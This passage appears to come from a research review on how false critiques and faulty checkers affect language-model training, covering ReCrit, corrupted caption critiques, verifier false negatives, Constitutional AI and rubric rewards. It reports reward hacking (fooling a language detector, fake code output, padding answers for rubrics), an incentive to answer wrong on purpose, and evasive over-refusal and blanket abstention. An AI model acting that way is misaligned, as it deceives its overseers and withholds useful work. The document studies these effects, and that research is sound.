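The reward differs by 1.6 between keeping a right answer and spoiling it, and by 1.1 between repairing a wrong answer and leaving it wrong. Spoiling a right answer therefore loses about one and a half times as much reward as failing to repair a wrong one, whereas under Critique-RL's correction reward it lost only a fifth as much.

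With these values, a model gets more reward for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. It could exploit this by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. Xu and colleagues reduced this incentive by applying the training mainly to the second answer, and first-answer accuracy changed little.

In the headline results, average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9-billion-parameter one. The averages cover tests on chemistry, biology and earth science. For the larger model, Xu and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time:

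| System | Repaired | Broken | Right after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward based on the four outcomes | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| With the chosen values | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| With training focused on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| With a finalization module | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

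After reinforcement learning with all the training features, the model changed about 4% of correct answers to wrong ones, down from about 6%, and corrected nearly three times as many wrong answers. This is evidence that a worker model can learn to resist unfounded criticism without ignoring all feedback.

The finalization module then reversed the reduction in broken answers. This second model reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. The complete system made about 10% of the initially correct answers wrong, more than the untrained model did. On the biology test, the smaller complete system made 29% of its correct answers wrong, although it fixed enough wrong answers to finish with a much higher score. The high final scores therefore don't show that ReCrit protects correct answers.

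ReCrit's templates also contain no arguments, so a model that learns to keep its answer when merely challenged may still abandon it after a false critique that explains the supposed error step by step.

### How strong the evidence for a habit is

There is only weak evidence that false critiques teach a worker model to change correct work. The experiments with SCoRe and ReCrit show that training can change how readily a model abandons correct answers, but they did not vary how many of the critiques were false.

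Two other results from ReCrit hint that models can learn a habit of switching answers. When Xu and colleagues raised the penalty for staying wrong from 0.1 to 0.4, the model repaired fewer wrong answers and spoiled more right ones. The stronger penalty apparently taught it to switch answers under pressure, though the cause was the reward rather than false feedback. They also found that heavier fine-tuning on examples tended to increase both repairs and damage, and the most affected version made more harmful changes than useful ones. In their main comparison, however, fine-tuning slightly increased damage for the smaller model and slightly reduced it for the larger one.

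*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, warns that models may learn to follow any critique, even an incorrect one. It supports this warning with older research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. That research makes the risk plausible but did not test the effect of training a worker model on false critiques.

Recent methods that train worker models on critiques try to filter out the false ones, which is sensible but leaves open how false critiques would affect the worker. Jin and colleagues trained a strong model with critiques from a weaker one, and kept a critique only if the revised answer was right and a separate check judged the critique relevant and useful. The strong model's average accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers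 did not compare this with training on unfiltered critiques, and accuracy alone can't show whether the model had become quicker to abandon right answers.

The filter could also let some false critiques through. If a critique wrongly faults a correct answer and the worker model ignores the critique, the revised answer is still correct, so only the check on relevance and usefulness can reject the critique.

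*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a stricter approach called CriticOPD. The critic sees only wrong answers, together with the reference solution, so it cannot attack correct ones. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for the standard version of the training. In a separate check without the reference solution, 73% to 81% of the errors the critic flagged were real, even though every solution it read was wrong.

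CriticOPD depends on an answer key, which developers don't have for tasks such as essay writing. For these tasks, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes alternating between training the critic and training the worker model, using successful revisions as the worker model's training data. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that this data should include examples where the right response to a critique is to leave the work unchanged.

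A direct test would train two copies of a worker model on the same problems, one with accurate critiques and one with a known share of false critiques mixed in. Both copies would then receive the same unfounded criticism of correct answers. If the copy trained on false critiques abandoned more correct answers, it would have learned to give in to unfounded criticism. The captioning experiments in the next section come closer to this test because they train on deliberately corrupted critiques.

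## A captioning model trained on deliberately corrupted critiques

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Harvard trained a model on experts' critiques of video captions, then repeated the training with critiques they had corrupted in different ways.

### From draft to corrected caption

Each training example had a draft caption, an expert's critique and a corrected caption. A model wrote the draft from visual features that people had labeled, such as camera shake. An expert explained what was wrong or missing and how to fix it, and a model used this critique to rewrite the caption. The expert revised the critique until the new caption was accurate, and a second expert checked the result.

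In one video, two hands throw tomatoes at a sheet of glass. The draft caption described the hands as bluish-green. The expert wrote that they were light-skinned, that the wall behind the glass looked like a garage door, and that a shadow on it seemed to be a person's. The corrected caption included all three points.

The team collected about 20,000 examples from some 4,000 videos and kept 5,000 for testing. They then had language models corrupt the experts' critiques in three ways:

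- **A false point put in.** The critique of the tomato video might now claim that the hands wore black gloves. The false point was either added to the true ones or replaced one of them.
- **A true point left out.** The critique might no longer mention the garage door.
- **The remedy left out.** The critique might say that the hands were not bluish-green without giving their real color.

This was supervised training, not reinforcement learning: the model, Qwen3-VL-8B, learned to reproduce the text in its training examples.

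### What the corrupted critiques did

The team tested each trained model on writing captions, choosing the better of two captions, and writing critiques. The last row shows a model trained only to write captions.

| Critiques in the training data | Captions (BLEU-4) | Better caption chosen | Critiques (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Sound, before the second expert's check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
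| Remedy left out | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| True point left out | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| False point put in | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| None | 12.0 | 50.9% | 5.5 |

BLEU-4 measures how closely a model's wording matches an expert's, on a scale from 0 to 100:

BLEU-4 = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

Here *p*₁ is the share of the model's words that also appear in the expert's text, *p*₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. *B* lowers the score of a text that is shorter than the expert's. Good captions can score low because there are many ways to describe a video. A serious mistake may lower the score only slightly, since writing "left" for "right" changes just one word. The team found that BLEU-4 ranked pairs of captions as human ratings did 95.4% of the time, but some of those captions had been made false in every detail, which makes them easy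 to rank.

The model trained on false critiques wrote captions about as well as the model trained on no critiques, so false critiques seem to have removed the whole benefit of critique training for captioning. The lower score for writing critiques is less surprising, because the model had learned to imitate false critiques and the test compared its critiques with sound ones.

The middle measure is how often the model scored the corrected caption higher than the draft. Guessing would succeed half the time, so 47.1% is worse than chance, and with thousands of test pairs the shortfall is unlikely to be luck. Before this training, the model chose the corrected caption only 38.4% of the time, so it already tended to prefer the drafts. Training with false critiques reduced that tendency but did not remove it, so the result doesn't show that false critiques taught the model to prefer bad captions.

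It is also unclear why false critiques hurt this measure so much. In the standard training, the model learned to choose between captions from examples that labeled corrected captions "Yes" and flawed drafts "No". If the corrected captions stayed the same, those examples were still correct, and the false critiques must have disrupted the task anyway. If the team had a model rewrite the captions to follow the corrupted critiques, the captions labeled "Yes" would have contained new errors, which would easily explain the drop. The appendix includes the prompts used to corrupt the critiques but doesn't specify whether the captions changed too.

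The damage came from presenting false critiques as correct, not from including them at all. The standard training data also included some, as examples of bad critiques that the model had to label "No".

### Whether false points are worse than missing ones

The model trained on false critiques did worse on all three measures than the one trained on incomplete critiques. The comparison isn't fair enough to show that a critic should stay silent when in doubt.

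First, some of the false critiques were also incomplete, because a false point had replaced a true one. Critiques with an added false point are a cleaner test, because the prompt required keeping everything the expert had written. But the published results combine the two kinds.

The amount of corruption probably differed too. If a draft needed no changes, the expert said so, and the critique had no true point to leave out. The team could still add a false point to such a critique, so they could corrupt more of the data by adding false points than by removing true ones.

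If a critique made only one point, the prompt for leaving out a point replaced the whole critique with a statement that the caption was accurate. As a result, some of the "incomplete" critiques wrongly approved flawed captions.

The gap in captioning was also only 0.4 points, which could easily disappear if the training were repeated. The gaps on the other two measures, 9.5 and 6.8 points, are harder to dismiss. A fairer test would take two copies of each critique, add one false point to the first and remove one true point from the second, and leave all the captions unchanged.

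### Checkers that reject correct answers

The nearest evidence from reinforcement learning comes from automatic checkers. When developers train a model on mathematics problems, a program typically compares each final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Rejecting a correct answer is the same mistake as a false critique, but without an explanation that could mislead anyone. Researchers call this error a false negative because they count acceptance as the positive result.

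Such mistakes are common. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Often the checker failed to recognize an answer expressed in words, formatted differently or written in another notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not the checker's false-alarm rate.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and collected figures from which false-alarm rates follow:

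| Checker | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules, mathematics | 7–14% |
| Fixed rules, general science | 42–65% |
| Language model, mathematics | 16% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39% |

These rates come from different tests, so they don't rank the checkers.

Wrong rejections slow learning partly by hiding a model's rare successes. Many training methods, including the one Xu and colleagues used, have the model answer each problem several times and compare the rewards. If the model gets one answer out of eight right and the checker rejects it, all eight receive 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of problems, but the model had actually given no correct answer for only 35%.

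Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck rejected answers. Training with its help raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. For the first model, nearly all of the gain came from a test whose answers are hard to check, while scores on the other three tests changed by about a point in either direction. The training problems were also known to cause wrong rejections, so the checker's mistakes may do even less harm in ordinary training.

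### Why random errors can average out

As with raters' wrong labels, the pattern of a checker's errors can matter more than their number. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times. Two answers are correct using method A, two are correct using method B, and four are wrong. The table gives each answer's score relative to the group, calculated as in CTRL.

| Checker | Method A (correct) | Method B (correct) | Wrong answers |
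|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Rejects two correct answers at random | +0.58 on average | +0.58 on average | −0.58 |
| Rejects both answers that use method B | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The checkers in the last two rows make the same number of mistakes. When the rejections are random, both methods still score higher than the wrong answers on average, so the model learns the right thing, but more slowly. When the checker always rejects method B, the model learns to avoid it even though it works.

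A simple formula gives the strength of the signal that survives random errors. If a checker rejects a share *a* of correct answers (its false-alarm rate) and a share *r* of wrong ones (its recall), correct answers earn an average reward of 1 − *a* and wrong ones earn 1 − *r*. The difference is

(1 − *a*) − (1 − *r*) = *r* − *a*.

A perfectly accurate checker gives a difference of 1. The critic described at the start, with a recall (*r*) of 80% and a false-alarm rate (*a*) of 10%, gives 0.7. As long as *r* is greater than *a*, the average reward favors correct answers. If the two are equal, the reward carries no information, and if *a* is greater, training favors wrong answers.

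### When training tolerates the noise

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on basic programming problems. They reversed the test results for the model's whole group of answers on a random share of problems, choosing again each time a problem came up. The final score stayed within one point of normal training when they reversed up to 20% of groups and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The formula predicts a weaker signal but not a reversed one, since *r* − *a* is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 when 30% of results are reversed.

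The test had only 90 problems, and the results at 20% are compatible with a loss of nearly three points. Errors in individual answers did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score by roughly three to five points, although most of those settings had only one or two training runs.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of problems, nearly the 76% it scored with accurate rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of problems, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower the final score when training stops after a fixed number of steps or penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior.

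### Systematic errors and what models learn from them

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built checkers with deliberate blind spots and used them to train models on arithmetic. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. An OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words, which fooled the program that detected the language.

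In both cases the systematic error taught the model a habit that did not make its arithmetic worse. A checker that rejects a useful method would do more damage if no other method worked as well. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, all the answers get the same reward, so the model learns nothing about that subject.

Wrongly accepting bad answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write what looked like code and its output, with an arbitrary number as the result. According to Gupta and Joshi, it solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) weakened an exact checker in seven ways and also found that models exploited overly generous checkers, while noise only diluted learning. Errors that left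 the ranking of answers unchanged did no harm, so a checker that is equally harsh on every answer should be harmless in this kind of training.

Even when errors are random, wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can have different effects. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on about 10,000 programming problems with randomly altered verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that the model solved 20.8% of test problems after training with accurate verdicts. When *r* − *a* was 0.3, it solved 16.0% if most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% if most were wrong acceptances.

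A critic that wrongly accepts an answer has missed a flaw, so these results suggest that missed flaws do more harm than false ones. In the captioning experiment, false points seemed worse than missing ones. The training methods may explain the difference. In supervised training, the model learns to copy the false critique. In reinforcement learning, a wrong rejection only withholds a reward, which the model can still earn another way, while a wrong acceptance rewards a bad answer and makes it more likely.

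### Whether a critic's errors are random

Errors will average out only if they are close to random, and those of real checkers often aren't. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. If a checker was wrong about one answer in a group, it was more likely to be wrong about the others, with a correlation of 0.53. For averaging out errors, eight answers were then worth only

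8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

independent ones. The errors clustered strongly for answers with square roots and hardly at all for answers with units. Some of the clustering may simply reflect hard problems, on which all eight answers are difficult to judge. Errors that cluster within one problem can also still average out across many problems, unless the checker makes the same mistake on all of them.

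AI critics are unlikely to do better, since their false claims also cluster, as Zubeldia and colleagues found in mathematics. Adding critics may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

The review also describes a checker that worked without an answer key, as most AI critics must. It rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest quarter. A model trained with such a checker would miss about half the rewards for its correct answers to the hardest problems, which it most needed to learn from.

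## Constitutional AI and the pull towards evasive and hedged answers

A worker model can avoid criticism without getting better at its task by attaching a caveat to every claim, leaving claims out, or declining to answer. Anthropic saw this problem early in an assistant it had trained on human feedback, and one aim of its 2022 method, Constitutional AI, was to stop the assistant from being evasive. In this method, a model criticized its own answers, and its criticisms were often wrong.

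### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that had learned only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. They wanted to make it harmless without paying people to label harmful answers. Instead they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and trained in two stages. The first stage works as follows:

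1. A prompt asks for something harmful, such as help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model answers.
2. An instruction based on a randomly chosen principle asks the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and the model writes a critique.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions.
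5. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to harmless prompts.

The second stage replaces the first stage's written critiques with comparisons. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on people's choices about which answers were more helpful, then used it for reinforcement learning.

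### Inaccurate critiques that did little harm

Bai and colleagues read critiques by their largest model and found that many were inaccurate or overstated. The revised answers were still generally less harmful than the originals.

The example in the Constitutional AI paper begins with a question about how to steal from a grocery store. The first critique rightly objected to the model's practical tips, and the first revision replaced them with a suggestion to try food banks. The second critique called this perfect. The third said the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already did, and the model added a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth said that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the question hadn't mentioned any, and the final revision no longer said that theft is illegal.

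So one false critique made the answer preachier, and a very doubtful one removed a relevant fact. Neither made the answer harmful again.

The choice of prompts probably helped limit false critiques. Every prompt in this part of the training was meant to draw out a harmful answer, so most first drafts were flawed and the critic had few good ones to spoil. Anthropic did not put the answers to harmless prompts through the critique loop. If it had, the critic might have produced many false critiques, because the instruction to find what was harmful presupposes a fault.

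Bai and colleagues also had models revise their answers without writing a critique first. A preference model trained on people's judgments scored both kinds of revision for harmlessness. Critiques clearly helped small models but made almost no difference for large ones. The instruction to remove harmful content seems to account for most of the improvement in large models, which may be another reason why bad critiques did little damage. Anthropic kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

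A harmlessness score doesn't show whether an answer is needlessly cautious. With each revision, the model's answers scored higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. Some of that loss was intended, because a model that refuses to help someone steal is less helpful to that person.

### Stock phrases, harshness and evasion

With too much reinforcement learning, the models became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added the same reassurances to most answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

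Bai and colleagues describe this as Goodharting, where training optimizes a score so hard that it stops tracking quality. The example shows how a model can learn to overuse a phrase that suits some answers when the phrase keeps earning reward. It is not evidence about false critiques, because this stage used comparisons.

The researchers tried several remedies and judged the results mostly by reading the answers. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers, and they used all 16 principles to label the comparisons. They also made the labels less extreme by limiting the feedback model's probabilities to between 40% and 60% when it reasoned before choosing, because it usually gave one answer a probability near 100%.

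The older assistant was evasive and often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that", because Anthropic had asked raters to choose the more harmless answer and a refusal is harmless. The models trained with Constitutional AI were almost never evasive and usually explained their objections to a request. Inaccurate critiques therefore don't always make a model evasive, at least when the drafts they criticize are mostly bad and the principles allow a substantive answer.

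Later developers changed the source of the feedback and its form. The survey *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes findings that AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, which led to a proposal to combine it with human feedback. The survey calls AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias" because it is consistent, so any flaw in its principles is consistently passed on to the trained model. Other developers replaced the fixed constitution with rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach back to Constitutional AI.

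### When a false-flagging critic makes hedging pay

A simple calculation illustrates how false critiques could encourage hedging. Suppose a worker model is about to say something true. The critic flags the plain statement with probability *f* and a hedged version with probability *h*, and each flag costs *c* points of reward. Hedging also costs *v* points because the answer becomes less useful. On average, the plain statement loses *cf* points and the hedged one loses *ch* + *v*, so hedging earns more when

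*c*(*f* − *h*) > *v*.

If the critic flags 20% of plain true statements and 5% of hedged ones, and each flag subtracts 1 point and hedging subtracts 0.1, the plain version loses an average of 0.20 points and the hedged version 0.15. Training would favor the caveat even though the statement is certainly true. If the critic flagged only 10% of plain true statements, the plain version would lose an average of 0.10 points, and training would favor it.

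Real models are often unsure, and then a caveat can be worth having. Let *q* be the chance that the statement is true, and suppose the critic flags 80% of false statements when they are plain and 40% when they are hedged. With the same costs, hedging pays when

*q*(*f* − *h*) + 0.4(1 − *q*) > 0.1.

| True statements flagged, plain | True statements flagged, hedged | Hedging pays when the chance of being right is |
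|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | below 75% |
| 10% | 5% | below 86% |
| 20% | 5% | anything, even 100% |

With the critic in the top row, readers can infer from a caveat that the model is less than 75% sure. They learn nothing from caveats with the critic in the bottom row, because every statement gets one.

The model could also leave the statement out, which avoids any flag. It gains by doing this when *cf* is greater than the value of including the statement. But if the critic flags hedged true statements more often than plain ones, *f* − *h* is negative, and the model never gains by hedging a statement it is certain is true.

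### Captions that left things out and answers that grew

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) comes closest to testing this, in an experiment where a Qwen model learned to write long image captions by reinforcement learning on 10,000 images. In one version, a Gemini model gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. The captions soon contained fewer invented details, but they also became much shorter and left out more of the picture. The effect was strongest when the Gemini model had no reference caption to compare with.

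The method that the paper proposes has the judge list the differences between the caption and a reference caption, check each one against the image, and record the errors on each side. Captions trained this way stayed longer and omitted fewer facts. The researchers were worried enough about hedging to guard against it twice. The judge had to count a hedge as an error when the image clearly supported a definite claim. A separate penalty applied once a caption used phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B" more often than a set allowance:

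*R* × e^(−*k* × excess phrases),

where *R* is the reward and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. The allowance leaves room for some natural uncertainty, but the penalty counts phrases without checking whether each doubt is justified.

The experiment did not vary how often the judge reported nonexistent errors. The single-score judge may have been perfectly accurate about invented details but too lenient about omissions. In that case, shorter captions would have scored higher even without false critiques.

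Rubrics can push models the other way, towards longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with a judge checking each answer against a rubric. They found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out.

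After training on the medical questions with a strong judge, the model gave longer answers with more incorrect claims. Three leading models compared these answers with the untrained model's. When given the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, conciseness fell by 2.91 points and factual correctness by 0.85, while completeness rose by 1.07. A model can satisfy the criteria for disclaimers by adding boilerplate, but those criteria were only part of the 90.2%, so caveats may not explain most of the extra length.

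The judges erred mainly by giving undeserved credit. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two used in training, wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its decisions about medical criteria and wrongly withheld it in 6.8%, which is equivalent to making a false critique. Training with this judge did more damage than training with the stronger one, but the researchers only measured how models exploited undeserved credit, so the effect of undeserved criticism was not tested.

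*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger fall in quality on medical questions. After rubric training, a small Qwen model's answers were four times as long. Its score on the kind of rubric it had trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried.

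The researchers blame adding up points, which lets a model make up for missing the crucial decision by including many easy extras. Length itself was not the cause, since cutting the answers by 42% did not change the physicians' score. When the researchers edited answers before any training to test the reward, recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it, and merely naming a relevant item raised it by 7.3 points. They then grouped the criteria so that a group counted only if every criterion in it was met, and added conditions that would void a group. With these changes, the physicians' score after training was 36.8, which was better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's score.

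A critic that wrongly reported omissions would presumably encourage padding too, but neither rubric study tested this.

"Hedging" can also mean covering several possibilities. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrote search queries for a video service and learned to add clauses mentioning several things the user might have meant. The model that scored the queries gave slightly higher scores for wider keyword coverage. The reward clearly produced these hedging clauses, but it did so because the scorer was too lenient.

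### Needless defensive code

A programmer whose reviewer keeps imagining crashes may add checks for things that can't happen. Models could learn the same habit from a critic, but the evidence is thin. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, cites one project in which repeated rounds of security refinement produced overengineered, low-quality code. Training on that code made models less useful for programming. The review doesn't report how many of the security complaints were false, though later rounds may have kept producing complaints after the real flaws were gone, as in the grocery store example.

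Coding agents also run more tests than they need, a habit that can persist without false critiques. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) notes that agents rerun the same test on unchanged code. Over-defensive attempts succeeded as often as the others, so rewarding success doesn't discourage the extra tests. The researchers added a penalty for disproportionate checking, but the problem was no less common after 12 rounds of training. In one setting, 71% of the groups of attempts gave the model nothing to learn from because every attempt in the group had received the same reward.

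Defensive code is sometimes needed. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found that an average of 43.1% of model-written code was less robust than human-written code for the same task. The less robust code often lacked a check for missing input values. A critic that asked for such a check would often have been right, so training a model to ignore these requests would make its code worse.

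### Rewards for guessing and rewards for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, which discourages caution. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

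"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If *t* is 90%, each mistake loses 9 points. A model that is exactly 90% sure would gain 0.9 points on average from being right and lose 0.9 from being wrong, so answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

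*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same idea in training. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *λ* points, so abstaining has the higher expected score when the model's confidence is below *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

This rule assumes that the grader is right. If the grader catches every wrong answer but also rejects a share *a* of right ones, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above

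*λ* / ((1 + *λ*)(1 − *a*)).

When *λ* is 9 and the grader never rejects a right answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. If the grader rejects 5% of right answers, the threshold rises to about 95%. If it rejects 10%, the threshold reaches 100%, and "I don't know" becomes the best reply to every question. When *λ* is 1, the same 10% raises the threshold only from 50% to 56%. False rejections are therefore most likely to cause blanket refusals where developers punish mistakes most heavily. Rule-based checkers do reject right answers, for example when an answer is in a format they don't recognize.

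Training experiments confirm that models respond to these incentives. *TruthRL* (2025) tested three rewards for abstaining. A reward of −0.5 led to more invented answers, +0.5 led to excessive abstention, and 0 gave the best balance.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a small model that could correctly answer 70% of a set of school mathematics problems. They gave it a fixed reward for saying "I don't know" and a reward for an answer only if it was right. When the fixed reward was high enough, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems, so it must have abstained on many it could have solved.

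In another of their experiments, two models judged whether programs had bugs. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, while answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail. When the reward for "buggy" was about three times the level that would make the two verdicts equally rewarding, both models called roughly half of the correct programs buggy. Rewards can thus lead models to make false criticisms as well as give timid answers.

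In these experiments, either the graders were accurate or the researchers set the rewards. The results show that a model will switch to a safe reply when that gets a higher reward, but not how many false critiques it would take to give the safe reply the higher reward.

### Kimi K2 and critics that punish caveats

Some developers deliberately penalize hedging. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that judged its own answers during part of its training. For requests with no checkable answer, the model wrote several replies and then, acting as critic, compared them in pairs using rubrics. Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from tasks that a program could check, to keep its judgments from drifting.

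The rubrics favor brief, relevant replies and a single clear answer when the user wants a choice. They forbid praising the question at the start, explaining why the reply is good, and using disclaimers or hedges such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot acknowledges that these rules may favor replies that merely sound confident, and that the model may overstate its certainty when a question is ambiguous. The company doesn't report how often this happened.

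In terms of the hedging condition, Moonshot's rules make *h* larger than *f*. They should discourage the empty caveats that a false-flagging critic encourages, but they also discourage useful ones. When a model is unsure, saying so is not a defect, so a critic that marks down the caveat is making a false critique.

Caveats give some information about whether an answer is wrong. In tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. The signal was weak, because 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. A critic that penalized every caveat would remove this signal, while one that kept flagging plain true statements would weaken it further by encouraging caveats on correct answers. To reward useful caveats, a critic has to judge whether the doubt is justified, which is often as hard as judging whether the claim is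 true.
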